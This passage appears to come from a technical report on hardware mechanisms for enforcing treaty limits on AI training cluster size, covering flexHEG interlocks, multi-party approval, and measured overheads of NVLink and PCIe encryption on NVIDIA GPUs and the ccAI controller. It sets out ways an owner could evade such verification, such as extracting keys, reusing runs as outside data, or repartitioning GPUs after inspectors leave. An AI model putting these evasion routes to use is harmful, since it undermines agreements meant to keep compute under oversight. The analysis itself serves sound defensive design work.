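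Two clusters could also get around the limit by exchanging updates through a shared storage server, without a direct link. Each cluster has to save its weights from time to time in case of a failure, and the other could load them. To prevent this, an authority would have to include storage in the graph or control what each cluster loads.

Petrie and Aarne discuss this problem in a related scheme, which limits the total number of operations used to produce a model instead of the number of accelerators. Each interlock logs how many operations its own accelerator has performed and how many each other accelerator has performed in contributing to its data. It sends the log before any data, and the receiver keeps the highest count for each source. The log needs a separate entry for each source because data can return to an accelerator it came from. If one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and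 sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 and sends it back, a single running total would count the first 2,000 twice. For a million sources, the log would be about 30 MB.

An owner could defeat the log by presenting the results of one run as outside data for the next. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that outside data should need either an auditor's approval or a waiting period before it enters the cluster. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, reaching 10²⁷ would take more than two years. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder clusters that train together in parallel. The interlock could impose that shorter delay itself, but it would need a large buffer. At 64 GB/s, five seconds of data is 320 GB, more than the memory of a Rubin GPU.

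### One key for all of a sender's receivers

AI workloads often send the same data to many receivers. If every pair of nodes had its own session key, a sender would have to encrypt that data separately for each receiver. Petrie and Aarne therefore give each sender one key, which all its receivers share. This also makes it easier to avoid repeating a nonce, because only one device is supposed to encrypt with each key, and that device can use a single counter.

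The drawback is that AES-GCM uses the same key to create and check messages, so any receiver with a sender's key can read everything the sender transmits to the group and forge messages in the sender's name. Normally the enclosure prevents the owner from using the keys this way. But if the owner extracted the keys from one node in a fully connected cluster of 10,000, it would also have the session keys of all the others. It could then load them into chips without an interlock and connect those chips to the same switch.

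Petrie and Aarne propose a partial remedy against forgery. Each sender would hash the data it transmits and occasionally sign a hash of those hashes with its private key, which no other node has. A receiver that had accepted a forged message would find that its own record didn't match the signed hash. The AES-GCM tags couldn't replace the hashes, because someone who knows the session key can construct a different message with the same tag. The interlock would therefore have to hash the traffic as well as encrypt it. The receiver would also discover the forgery only after using the data, and the protocol would have to distinguish forged messages from dropped packets.

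Signatures don't prevent anyone from reading the traffic. They also don't help if unapproved chips send their data under the compromised node's identity, since the owner may have extracted that node's private key too. A separate key for each pair of nodes would keep the compromised node from reading messages between other nodes, but unapproved chips could still impersonate it. One possible sign of this would be a node that seems to send more data than its link can carry. But each receiver gets only its own share of the traffic, so the guarantee processors would have to compare totals.

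### Checking one block in two hundred

Petrie and Aarne describe a method that needs less computation, for an interlock that is too slow to encrypt everything. Two guarantee processors privately agree on a key and a random seed. The seed determines which blocks of data receive a genuine authentication tag, on average one in N. The other blocks carry fake tags that look the same. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine tags.

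If the sender tags one block in 100 and the receiver checks half of those, each altered block has a 1 in 200 chance of detection. For alterations scattered at random, the chance that m of them all escape is:

(1 − 1/200)^m

A single altered block goes undetected 99.5% of the time. The chance that every altered block goes undetected falls to 61% with 100 blocks and 0.7% with 1,000. An owner could therefore probably change a few important values without being caught, but would almost certainly be caught replacing a whole set of gradients. Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating high-priority blocks, such as the operation log.

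An attacker who knew which blocks carry genuine tags would alter only the others. The encryption hardware therefore has to run constantly, so that its activity doesn't reveal when it produces a genuine tag. The receiver's response to a bad tag also has to be somewhat unpredictable, or the owner could use a spare device to test which changes go unnoticed.

These checks can't control which chips join a cluster because the data travels unencrypted. A chip without an interlock could connect to the switch and read everything the approved chips send, and the sender's interlock couldn't prevent it. The checks work better against unapproved senders, since an approved chip would soon detect a stream of data without valid tags. But controlling membership also requires controlling which chips can read the data, so the sender has to encrypt all of it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's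 NVLink traffic would take roughly 3% of the chip's computing power.

### Who should sign the approvals

Anyone who holds or steals the authority's private key can approve any cluster. Petrie and Aarne therefore describe a system in which k of n authorized parties have to sign. They apply it to firmware updates, which the processor installs only if they have valid signatures from at least k different parties. An update could change the list of parties or the number of signatures required. The same procedure could govern cluster approvals, but it would have to cover firmware updates too, because someone who controlled the firmware could remove the need for approval altogether.

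The choice of k is difficult when the parties are rivals. A bloc with k votes can approve its own clusters, and a bloc with n − k + 1 votes can block everyone else's. If only two rival states vote, each can approve whatever it likes when one signature is enough, and each can stop the other from forming a cluster when both must sign. Adding a neutral state can prevent both problems. For example, if two blocs have two votes each, the neutral state has one, and an approval needs three signatures, neither bloc can approve its own clusters or block the other's without the neutral state's support.

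This puts the neutral state under heavy pressure from both blocs, which first have to agree on a state. To approve a cluster, though, the state would only need to know the device IDs and the links between them. It wouldn't need access to models or code.

Aarne and Petrie discuss a different arrangement for operating licenses, which chips would need in order to keep running. Any one of several major states could issue a license, so all of them would have to agree to disable someone's chips. This protects against abuse, but it wouldn't work for cluster approvals, because a state in the group could approve its own clusters. An agreement could let any one state renew a cluster within the limit but require several to approve a larger one.

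### Halting or sabotaging another state's cluster

An authority could do damage just by approving requests slowly. Hardware failures regularly force operators to replace chips, and each replacement has a new device ID, so it needs a new approval. If each approval took a week, a large cluster would gradually lose chips. To prevent this, the authority could approve spares in advance, as long as the total stayed within the limit.

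Approvals that expire give their issuer more control. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could ignore a new rule unless its chips needed a regular license, perhaps every three months, that required the latest firmware. But the issuer could also stop the chips by withholding a license. Approvals without an expiry date would protect the owner from this, but they would make it impossible to reduce the size of a cluster later.

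This power might be the purpose of some agreements. Aarne and Petrie consider giving each bloc the ability to disable much of the other's AI hardware, though they don't expect the blocs to use it regularly. A state that was falling behind could use this ability to press the leader to slow down or share its technology. A leading state would have little reason to accept this unless it feared the alternatives more.

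The overview by Petrie and colleagues describes one safeguard against remote destruction. The system that detects tampering and disables the chip would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it with a message. This would protect the hardware, but the interlock could still stop a cluster's training by refusing to pass data. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that small clusters with limited network bandwidth should always be able to run any computation. In a dispute, a state could then still use its chips for some work, but it would lose its large training runs. Aarne and Petrie warn that if this permanent minimum contained a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the users' cooperation.

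Sabotage could also be much harder to notice. Petrie and Aarne compare it to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, and describe small errors that would disrupt AI development without an obvious cause. An interlock could introduce such errors by changing numbers in a message after decrypting it. The authentication check would not catch the change because the message would already have passed it.

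One defense is to give neither bloc sole control of the processor. Aarne and Petrie consider sending everything through two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Neither processor could then secretly alter the data or approve a cluster on its own, but either could openly stop the device by producing a wrong output. With three processors and a majority vote, a single faulty one couldn't stop the device, but the blocs would have to agree on who makes the third. Building processors for each other's chips wouldn't solve the problem either, because each bloc could hide flaws in the licensing mechanism and use them to restrict the other's chips, though Aarne and Petrie think this approach might work for enclosures.

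If one state finds a way around the interlock, the limit still binds the other. The second state would have to defeat the protection on its own chips before it could respond, and the first could meanwhile refuse to sign an update that fixed the flaw. Largely for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one in which the hardware enforces the rules. The protocol for forming clusters also allows for verification alone. The authority could record every declared graph without the power to refuse it, and a state that found its rival building a cluster above the limit could immediately enlarge its own.

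## Encryption on NVLink, from the H100 to Vera Rubin

The flexHEG interlock is still a design, but NVIDIA already sells accelerators that encrypt their scale-up links as part of confidential computing. Researchers have measured the overhead of this encryption. NVIDIA's handling of the keys also suggests what a treaty body would have to change.

### What each generation encrypts

NVIDIA released confidential computing for the H100 in 2023. At first, a customer got one GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine (a simulated computer whose memory the operator cannot read), so there was no NVLink traffic to protect. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that all data entering or leaving the GPU is encrypted using AES-GCM with 256-bit keys.

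A later mode, Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs of an H100 or H200 server. According to NVIDIA's white paper and release notes, the released mode encrypts PCIe traffic but not NVLink. NVIDIA announced it with the note "NV Link encryption removed", which suggests that an earlier version encrypted the link. In the developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user had heard that NVLink encryption on the H100 generation was slow, but a reply said that the mode does not encrypt NVLink at all.

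Other customers' software can't reach the unencrypted links, because one customer has the whole server. Someone who tapped the wires could still read the data. A reply in another thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms this and calls the mode an explicit trade-off between performance and security.

Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption circuits for NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode that encrypts the links between up to eight GPUs, but in release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025) allows only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine and calls this limit temporary. The hardware was evidently ready before the software. A forum user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption after an update to version 590 of the driver, the software through which the host processor controls a GPU.

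NVIDIA also sells Blackwell in racks of 72 GPUs, but those racks use its Grace host processor, for which NVIDIA lists no confidential computing support. The new Vera processor supports it, and in the Vera Rubin rack the protection extends to all 72 GPUs. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* describes a system that encrypts data across its high-speed interconnects.

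| System | Host to GPU | NVLink | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, first version | encrypted | not used | 1 GPU |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe | encrypted | not encrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Blackwell servers | encrypted | encrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin rack | encrypted | encrypted | 72 GPUs |

NVIDIA describes the Rubin platform's chips as in full production, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) reports that shipments began in August 2026. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* claims "near-unencrypted performance" for a whole Rubin rack, but the independent measurements come from Blackwell servers with at most eight GPUs.

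### Measurements on Blackwell

The most direct comparison is Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They work at Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but have a commercial interest in confidential computing. They ran the same tests on one server with confidential computing on and off, using the same GPUs, disks and models. The table shows their results for traffic between four B200s.

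| Test | Off | On | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from one GPU to another, by copy hardware | 774 GB/s | 690 GB/s | −11% |
| Copy from one GPU to another, by compute cores | 716 GB/s | 585 GB/s | −18% |
| Summing data across GPUs (all-reduce) | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| Each GPU sending different data to every other | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay for a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | about 4 times as long |

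The first two rows show the published totals divided by twelve, because those totals are far above what one GPU can send and appear to be sums over all twelve sender-receiver pairs. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for the third and fourth rows, but their own bandwidth figures give 16% and 13%.

Authentication tags may account for part of the lost bandwidth. A full AES-GCM tag is 16 bytes, so adding one to every 256 bytes of data would take about 6% of the link's bandwidth. The extra 10.8 microseconds of delay matter more for small messages, because an encrypted link could carry more than 7 MB in that time.

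Asad and Grunseid tested training on eight GPUs, using two models with just over 40 billion weights each. Confidential computing added an overhead of 10% to 13%, which they attribute entirely to encrypted communication. If this is a loss of throughput, a run that would have taken 90 days takes 100 to 103. The overhead is surprisingly large for the drop in bandwidth. Summing data takes about 19% longer at 156 GB/s than at 185 GB/s, so slower transfers would explain the whole overhead only if the GPUs spent more than half of each training step waiting for them. Delays on small messages, or other parts of confidential computing, probably contribute.

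Inference can slow down much less. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. The loss depends on how engineers divide the model among the GPUs. When the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to each other, were split across GPUs, the loss grew from 9% with inputs of 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with 32,000, because the GPUs had to send more activations over NVLink for longer inputs. Another model, whose attention layers were not split, lost 11% with the shorter inputs and only 2% with the longer ones.

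NVIDIA's own measurements cover only inference. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives a headline figure of 98% of normal performance on B300 GPUs. The table behind that figure shows throughput losses between 1.0% and 7.5% across 14 combinations of input length and number of simultaneous requests. Only two of the 14 reach 98%, and the average loss is nearly 4%.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, copied data between two B300s at 510 GB/s while the driver reported that NVLink encryption was on. They did not repeat the copy without encryption, so their result confirms that the encrypted link is fast but does not show how much encryption slows it. They work at Phala, another confidential computing company. Neither team tapped the wires to check that the data on them was encrypted. The driver's report may be enough for a customer, but an inspector from a rival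 state would want the physical test.

### Costs that come from the host

Confidential computing also encrypts the commands that the host processor sends to the GPU, so some of the slowdowns in these studies are unrelated to links between accelerators. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing raised the time to submit one unit of work from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a simulated model that submitted about 181 units per token, this more than doubled the time for each step. When they recorded the whole sequence once and let the GPU replay it, the penalty fell to 4%. Inference software that had not been adapted to confidential computing lost 34% to 39% on a single GPU, with no NVLink traffic.

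Copies between host and GPU also slow down, from 55 GB/s to 11 GB/s in one program that Yin and Wang measured. The confidential virtual machine can't let the GPU read its private memory, so it places encrypted copies in a shared area, and the host does its share of the encryption in software. One processor core on Asad and Grunseid's server could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM, even using the processor's AES instructions.

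A treaty module on NVLink would not have to encrypt the host's commands, so it could avoid this overhead. But it could not use an ordinary processor to encrypt the NVLink traffic. A Blackwell GPU can send 900 GB/s over NVLink. At 13.9 GB/s per core, encrypting that would take 65 cores, and decrypting the incoming data would take another 65.

### Seventy-five operations per byte

Petrie and Aarne's estimate that encryption would take 3% of an H100's computing power starts from 75 operations per byte. For the H100's NVLink, the calculation is:

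900 GB/s × 75 operations per byte = 67.5 trillion operations per second

An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, so this is a little over 3%. Their line for PCIe gives a bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s and an overhead of 0.5%. The bandwidth must be a misprint, since 3,000 GB/s would take about 11%, while the H100's actual PCIe bandwidth of 128 GB/s gives 0.5%.

The GPU could not encrypt this traffic by giving up 3% of its capacity, because nearly all of those 2,000 trillion operations come from circuits that multiply matrices. AES substitutes bytes using a fixed table, rearranges them and XORs them with parts of the key. Matrix circuits are not built to do this, so encryption at link speed needs its own circuits.

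A fast AES engine works like an assembly line. With a 256-bit key, each 16-byte block goes through 14 rounds of processing. An engine with a separate circuit for each round can accept a new block on every clock cycle. At one billion cycles per second, it produces 16 GB/s of keystream. A further circuit calculates the authentication tag. Dividing the link's bandwidth by 16 GB/s gives the number of engines:

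| NVLink bandwidth per GPU | Each direction | Engines per direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 TB/s (Blackwell) | 0.9 TB/s | 57 | 114 |
| 3 TB/s (Rubin after the September 2026 cut) | 1.5 TB/s | 94 | 188 |
| 3.6 TB/s (Rubin's original target) | 1.8 TB/s | 113 | 226 |

The actual number of engines depends on how the designers divide the work. A Blackwell GPU has 18 separate NVLink links, each carrying 50 GB/s in each direction. Each link would need slightly more than three of these engines, so the designers would have to install a fourth on each link or run three a little faster.

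Intel engineers published figures for a small AES circuit in 2011. In *53 Gbps Native GF(2⁴)² Composite-Field AES-Encrypt/Decrypt Accelerator for Content-Protection in 45 nm High-Performance Microprocessors*, Mathew and colleagues report a circuit of 0.052 mm² that used 125 milliwatts. It encrypted 53 Gb/s with 128-bit keys and 38 Gb/s with 256-bit keys. Covering both directions of Blackwell's NVLink at the lower speed would take about 380 copies:

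- **Area:** 380 × 0.052 mm² ≈ 20 mm²
- **Power:** 380 × 0.125 W ≈ 48 W

Twenty square millimeters is about 2.5% of the H100's 814 mm² die. NVIDIA's current manufacturing processes are several generations newer than Intel's 45-nanometer process, so the same circuits would now be much smaller and use less power. The figures leave out the tag calculation and the wiring, which would add area and power. Even so, silicon area is unlikely to stop a chip designer from encrypting a scale-up link.

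The power use is harder to confirm by measuring finished GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing did not increase energy use, but the power readings they report are from single GPUs, whose NVLink circuits had nothing to encrypt.

The engines should add very little delay. Even if the sender has not prepared the keystream in advance, fourteen rounds at one billion cycles per second take 14 nanoseconds. The receiver needs the whole message to check its tag, but one engine can process 256 bytes in 16 cycles, or 16 nanoseconds. The measured delay rose by 10,800 nanoseconds, so most of the increase must come from something other than AES. Asad and Grunseid switched all of confidential computing on or off, including the protection of the virtual machine, so their comparison does not isolate the cause.

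### A separate module on every GPU

Unlike encryption circuits inside the GPU, a separate module would have to receive the signal on each wire, recover the data, encrypt it and transmit it again. It would handle incoming data the same way, but decrypt it instead. The module would therefore need twice as many high-speed connections as the GPU's NVLink port, half facing the GPU and half facing the switches.

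At Rubin's current speed, that is 3 TB/s on each side, or 6 TB/s in total. The rack's 36 NVLink switch chips together carry the traffic of 72 GPUs:

72 × 3 TB/s ÷ 36 = 6 TB/s per switch chip

Each module would thus need as much link capacity as one of NVIDIA's switch chips. The rack has 36 switch chips and would need 72 modules. In the version NVIDIA describes, every GPU can reach every other at full speed through a single switch, so each GPU presumably connects to all 36. That makes 2,592 connections per rack, and the modules would interrupt all of them.

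Sending and receiving the data again would probably use more power than encrypting it. Suppose the circuits that do this need 5 picojoules per bit, a reasonable assumption for fast electrical links. A module for Rubin handles 12 Tb/s each way on both of its sides:

12 Tb/s × 5 pJ per bit × 2 sides = 120 W

For a whole rack, this comes to about 8.6 kW, which the operator also has to remove as heat. A chiplet inside the GPU's package could use less power because its wires would be only millimeters long, but NVIDIA would have to design it in.

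The added delay might be tolerable. A message between two GPUs would pass through two modules, one at each end. If each took 100 nanoseconds to receive, encrypt and resend the data, a small write would take about 3.9 microseconds instead of 3.7, far less than the 14.5 microseconds measured on the B200. Nobody has built a module to confirm this.

Copper cables at these speeds work over only a meter or two, but a module that retransmits the signal restores its strength, so the cable from the module to the switch could be about as long as before. There is less room between the GPU and the module, because the wires connecting them have to stay inside the secure enclosure. In the Rubin rack, four GPUs share a tray, which plugs into a vertical bundle of NVLink cables at the rear. An adapter at that plug could leave NVIDIA's circuit boards unchanged, but the enclosure would then have to protect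 the entire tray, including the parts that technicians regularly replace.

The forum reply about Protected PCIe lists three obstacles to tapping NVLink. The protocol is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it is hard to get. The circuit board would probably need changes. The extra hardware could also disturb the signal enough to slow the link or corrupt data. All three obstacles apply equally to a treaty module that has to intercept the same wires.

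The proprietary protocol may be the hardest of these obstacles. A module has to leave addresses unencrypted for the switches and distinguish data from the messages that GPUs and switches use to set up a link, report errors and signal that they have room for more data. NVIDIA would have to disclose these details and keep them stable, or the module's makers would have to reverse-engineer them for every generation. If the makers need NVIDIA's help, the case for a module independent of the chip's manufacturer is much weaker, though inspectors could still examine the module's design.

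### Who can form an encrypted group today

NVIDIA permanently writes a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software. The GPU uses the key for attestation, in which it signs a report of its identity and configuration. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

The driver in the customer's virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU negotiate the key for traffic between the host and the GPU. Each side contributes a secret, and both calculate the same key without transmitting it. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the operator's software can't read the keys and that the system destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. They do not describe how the GPUs agree on their NVLink keys.

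The customer decides whether to trust the result, and no outside party has to approve the group. NVIDIA runs a service that checks attestation reports, but customers can also check them with their own software. The driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready, which the user can do manually, according to NVIDIA's release notes.

The operator decides which GPUs can form a group. On the eight-GPU B300 server that Yin and Wang describe, a host program called Fabric Manager divides the NVLink network into partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs. They started two confidential virtual machines at once, each with two GPUs, and each machine could see only its own pair. This is close to the separation that an agreement on cluster size would need.

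But the operator can undo this, and turning a partition on or off takes only 10 to 20 seconds. Under a limit of four GPUs, the operator could show inspectors two groups of four, shut both down after they leave, and turn on a partition of eight. This would take about a minute, not counting the time to restart the virtual machines. The customer can't verify which version of Fabric Manager set up the partition or where the switches send its traffic. Yin and Wang treat this as a gap in the customer's protection. An agreement would have the further problem that Fabric Manager belongs to the party whose clusters it is supposed to limit.

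### What a treaty body would have to change

The first change would be to make encryption compulsory. At present the operator chooses whether to turn on confidential computing when configuring the GPU. With it off, the GPUs communicate over NVLink unencrypted and somewhat faster. The GPU would have to block all outgoing NVLink traffic without an approved key.

Some of this might be possible on chips already in use. NVIDIA added multi-GPU encryption to the B200 through a software release after customers had the hardware, so software controls at least part of the setup. Whether an update could also permanently block unencrypted traffic depends on circuits that NVIDIA has not described in its white paper. The GPU itself would also have to reject older firmware, so that the owner could not undo the update. Attestation lets a customer detect old firmware and refuse to use the machine, but an owner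 evading a treaty would have no reason to refuse.

The GPU would also need to check a certificate from the treaty body before accepting an NVLink key, as in Petrie and Aarne's protocol for forming clusters. Fabric Manager could still arrange the connections but could no longer enlarge a group. Since the keys disappear when a virtual machine shuts down, the GPUs could repeat this check at each restart. If the treaty body wanted to reduce the size of a job that runs for months, the GPUs would need another check while the job is running.

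NVIDIA could still bypass all of this by using its firmware signing key to sign a version that skips the check. The United States could pressure NVIDIA to do so for American data centers, and other states might fear that NVIDIA would use the same power against theirs. A treaty would therefore have to extend Petrie and Aarne's requirement for several signatures to NVIDIA's firmware and let the signing parties inspect the firmware before they sign. They would also need a way to test whether the finished chip can secretly send plaintext.

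The physical protection would also have to improve. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential computing should resist basic physical attacks, such as placing a device on the PCIe connection to read the data, but they exclude sophisticated ones. That may be reasonable for a customer worried about a dishonest technician, but a treaty would need protection against a state with its own laboratories.

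Even with all these changes, NVLink keys would directly control groups of at most 72 GPUs in the current racks. They could keep an owner from dividing a rack differently or connecting several racks through additional NVLink switches, but not from exchanging gradients between two approved racks over the scale-out network. In August 2025, confidential computing slowed such exchanges because it did not support direct transfers between a GPU's memory and a network card, so the data had to go through the host. Enforcing a limit of 1,000 or 10,000 GPUs would require the same approval rules on the GPUs' other links.

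## ccAI, a security controller on the PCIe path

PCIe is easier to intercept than NVLink because its packet format is an industry standard and its data rates are much lower. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) aims to bring confidential computing to accelerators that have no encryption hardware of their own. The team works at two universities in Shenzhen and Hong Kong and at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Their design puts a separate module between the accelerator and the host's PCIe port, where it can block, decrypt or encrypt everything that passes between them. A treaty module would need the same position but would guard against a different party.

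### The controller and the adaptor

ccAI protects the data of a user who rents an accelerator together with a confidential virtual machine. The user does not trust the operator's software, and someone may also be tapping the PCIe connection. The hardware module, called the PCIe Security Controller, protects the accelerator, and a small program called the Adaptor handles encryption inside the virtual machine. The accelerator, its driver and the user's applications do not need to change.

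The controller reads the header of each packet, which gives the packet's type, sender, destination and address. A first table of rules blocks senders without permission. A second table determines how the controller treats the rest:

| Packet contents | Treatment |
|---|---|
| User data, model weights, results | encrypted and authenticated |
| Commands and settings that are not secret | authenticated but readable, with a check that the values are safe |
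| Interrupts and some read requests | forwarded unchanged |

Each rule takes 32 bytes, and the prototype reserves 4 KB for the tables, enough for 128 rules. The user can change the rules through the Adaptor, which sends them to the controller encrypted.

A third part of the controller stores its long-term keys and measures its firmware at startup. Before sending any data, the user asks for a signed report of these measurements. The virtual machine and the controller then agree on a session key and replace it before they run out of nonces.

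### From protected memory to the accelerator and back

Suppose the user sends a prompt to a language model on an A100. The prompt is in the virtual machine's private memory, which the A100 can't read. The driver tells the A100 to fetch it anyway, as it would on an ordinary server. The controller intercepts the request and records the address and length of the data. It writes these records in batches to a buffer in the virtual machine's memory, where the Adaptor reads them.

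The Adaptor encrypts the prompt and puts the ciphertext in a shared area of memory. The controller then receives a single message that the whole batch is ready. As the encrypted packets arrive, the controller checks their headers and matches each packet to its authentication tag, which travels in a separate packet. If the tag is correct, the controller decrypts the data, restores the original header and forwards the packet to the A100.

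The A100 sends the answer back as plaintext, the controller encrypts it, and the Adaptor decrypts it inside the virtual machine. When the job ends, both sides destroy the session key and the controller resets the A100 to clear its memory.

The short connection between the controller and the A100 carries plaintext, so Wang and colleagues propose sealing both in a chassis with pressure and temperature sensors. The signed report would include the sensor readings. They do not describe any attempt to break into such a chassis. The sensors would only report an intrusion, whereas the flexHEG designs include hardware that permanently disables the chip.

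### Five accelerators and nine models

The prototype controller is an Intel Agilex 7 FPGA in a server with 96 processor cores. Wang and colleagues connected it in turn to three NVIDIA GPUs (an A100, a T4 and an RTX 4090), an N150d from the Canadian company Tenstorrent and an S60 from the Chinese company Enflame. The prototype encrypts with 128-bit keys, while NVIDIA's confidential computing uses 256-bit keys. Encryption and integrity checks take up about 80% of the controller's logic.

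All the tests measured inference on one accelerator. The baseline for each figure is the same system without ccAI.

| Test | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B on the A100, one request of 64 to 2,048 tokens | total response time | +0.05% to +0.71% |
| Llama 2 7B on the A100, 1 to 96 requests of 128 tokens at once | total response time | +0.50% to +5.67% |
| Both Llama 2 tests | tokens per second | −0.05% to −5.37% |
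| Both Llama 2 tests | time to the first token | +0.60% to +6.13% |
| Nine models with 1.3 to 83 billion weights | total response time | +0.02% to +4.76% |
| Five accelerators, with a 7B or 1.3B model | total response time | +0.34% to +2.40% |

Wang and colleagues summarize the overhead as 0.05% to 5.67%, but their charts include values slightly outside that range. The low overhead depends on batching the messages between the Adaptor and the controller and on using the processor's AES instructions. Without these, responses took roughly eight to ten times as long.

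Inference on a single accelerator puts little load on PCIe, because the weights stay in the accelerator's memory once loaded and mostly commands and tokens cross the link after that. In one test, Wang and colleagues slowed PCIe down. At the normal speed of about 32 GB/s each way, ccAI added 0.68% to the response time. It added 4.55% at half that speed and 4.45% at a quarter. Another test limited the A100's memory, so that the software had to keep moving stored attention data to the host and back. ccAI then reduced performance by less than 2%, on top of the loss from swapping.

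Training across several accelerators would be a much harder test. A model with 7 billion weights has 14 GB of gradients at two bytes each. If these had to cross PCIe at every step, the transfer would take about 0.44 seconds at 32 GB/s. A controller running at a third of that rate would add almost a second to every step. Wang and colleagues do not report their controller's encryption speed in gigabytes per second, but they partly attribute the higher overhead on large models to the prototype's limited PCIe bandwidth.

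The host could be a bottleneck too, because NVIDIA's confidential computing software encrypts the traffic for each GPU on a single processor core. Asad and Grunseid found that using 16 threads instead of one slowed copies to a B200 from 10.2 GB/s to 5.4 GB/s. The Adaptor can spread the encryption over several cores, which should raise this limit.

Wang and colleagues also compare ccAI with the H100, citing earlier studies that found more than 20% additional latency on that GPU. Those studies used different machines and workloads, and software has improved since. Asad and Grunseid measured less than 1% overhead for confidential inference on a single B200 with well-adapted software. A separate controller is therefore not clearly faster than encryption built into the GPU, but it has the advantage of working with accelerators that lack built-in encryption.

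### PCIe's own encryption

The PCIe standard has an optional encryption feature called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which was added to the fifth generation of PCIe and is part of the sixth. With IDE, the PCIe ports at both ends of the connection contain the circuits that encrypt the data.

In a PCIe port, the transaction layer builds packets with a header and data, and the data link layer below it numbers the packets and resends any that arrive damaged. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), IDE works between these two layers. If noise on the wire damages a packet, the data link layer can therefore resend the encrypted version without involving IDE.

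*Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)* (Makaram and Harriman, 2021) describes link encryption for CXL, a related standard that runs over the same wiring. One of CXL's three protocols follows the PCIe rules for IDE. The ports use AES-GCM with 256-bit keys and a 12-byte tag. They encrypt the data but leave packet headers readable, and the tag covers both. Before the ports receive their keys, each device proves its identity by signing a random number with a private key. Together, these measures protect against someone who reads or alters the traffic or swaps a trusted device for another one.

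The sender can calculate one tag over a group of up to eight packets and attach it to the last one. According to SemiWiki, a bit in a short prefix shows the receiver whether a packet carries the tag, and grouping packets this way raises throughput.

The saving is easy to estimate. Intel's *Throughput for Posted Writes* gives 20 bytes of overhead for an ordinary packet with 256 bytes of data. IDE adds a 4-byte prefix to every packet and 12 bytes for each tag:

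| | Overhead per packet | Data as a share of traffic | Loss from IDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without IDE | 20 bytes | 92.8% | – |
| One tag per packet | 36 bytes | 87.7% | 5.5% |
| One tag per eight packets | 25.5 bytes | 90.9% | 2.0% |

Small packets lose more. With 64 bytes of data and a tag on every packet, the loss is 16%.

Sharing a tag also adds delay, because the receiver can't check the first packet until the last one has arrived. Eight packets of 256 bytes take about 35 nanoseconds on a link that carries 64 GB/s. Makaram and Harriman describe two ways to handle this delay in CXL's memory protocols, which send data in small fixed-size units called flits. In containment mode, the receiver holds the data until it has checked the tag, and five flits share each tag. In skid mode, the receiver passes the data on at once and checks the tag afterwards, so 128 flits can share one. Skid mode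 is faster, but the device may already have used forged data by the time a check fails. The port then drops all further protected traffic until the link resets.

The encryption itself adds little delay. Semiconductor Engineering's *Latency Considerations of IDE Deployment on CXL Interconnects* gives a minimum of 14 nanoseconds for a standard AES-GCM engine, the same as the estimate for an engine on NVLink. On a fast CXL link, this could still increase the delay by 40% or more. The article promotes a product from the chip designer Rambus that supposedly adds no delay. That is plausible if the circuit prepares its keystream in advance, but the article includes no measurements.

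With IDE, the port encrypts data as it leaves, so the host would no longer need slow software encryption. But in early 2025, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) noted that even commercial confidential GPU services could not yet use such hardware. In December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center also published three flaws in the IDE specification that could cause a receiver to accept old or incorrect data. Intel and AMD confirmed that the flaws affected their products.

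### Two places for the same encryption

IDE needs support from the accelerator and the host, which rules out the A100 and most other older chips. ccAI works with these chips because the controller does the decryption for them. This compatibility is the experiment's most useful result for an agreement that has to cover accelerators already in data centers. The module worked with chips from three manufacturers without changes to the chips or their drivers. Wang and colleagues said in their conference talk that a ccAI product had been released.

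A module could also be useful between two devices that support IDE, but it would have to fit the way they share keys. In IDE, a link stream joins two directly connected ports, and Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* explains that it can't be set up with an unexpected switch in between. A module on that path would have to hold a key for each side and decrypt and re-encrypt everything. IDE's other kind, a selective stream, can pass through switches, which forward the packets without being able to read the data. A module in a switch's position could still read the headers and block packets between devices that aren't approved to communicate.

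Blocking by address would require neither encryption at terabit rates nor keys. But it would leave the choice of keys to the host. In *ACAI* (2023), a design that uses IDE with Arm processors, a trusted program on the host sets up new keys for the ports on the host and the accelerator. A treaty body could not rely on such a program if the owner could replace it. The body would need ports that accept keys only with its approval, which would again require changes to the chips.

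### When the user owns the machine

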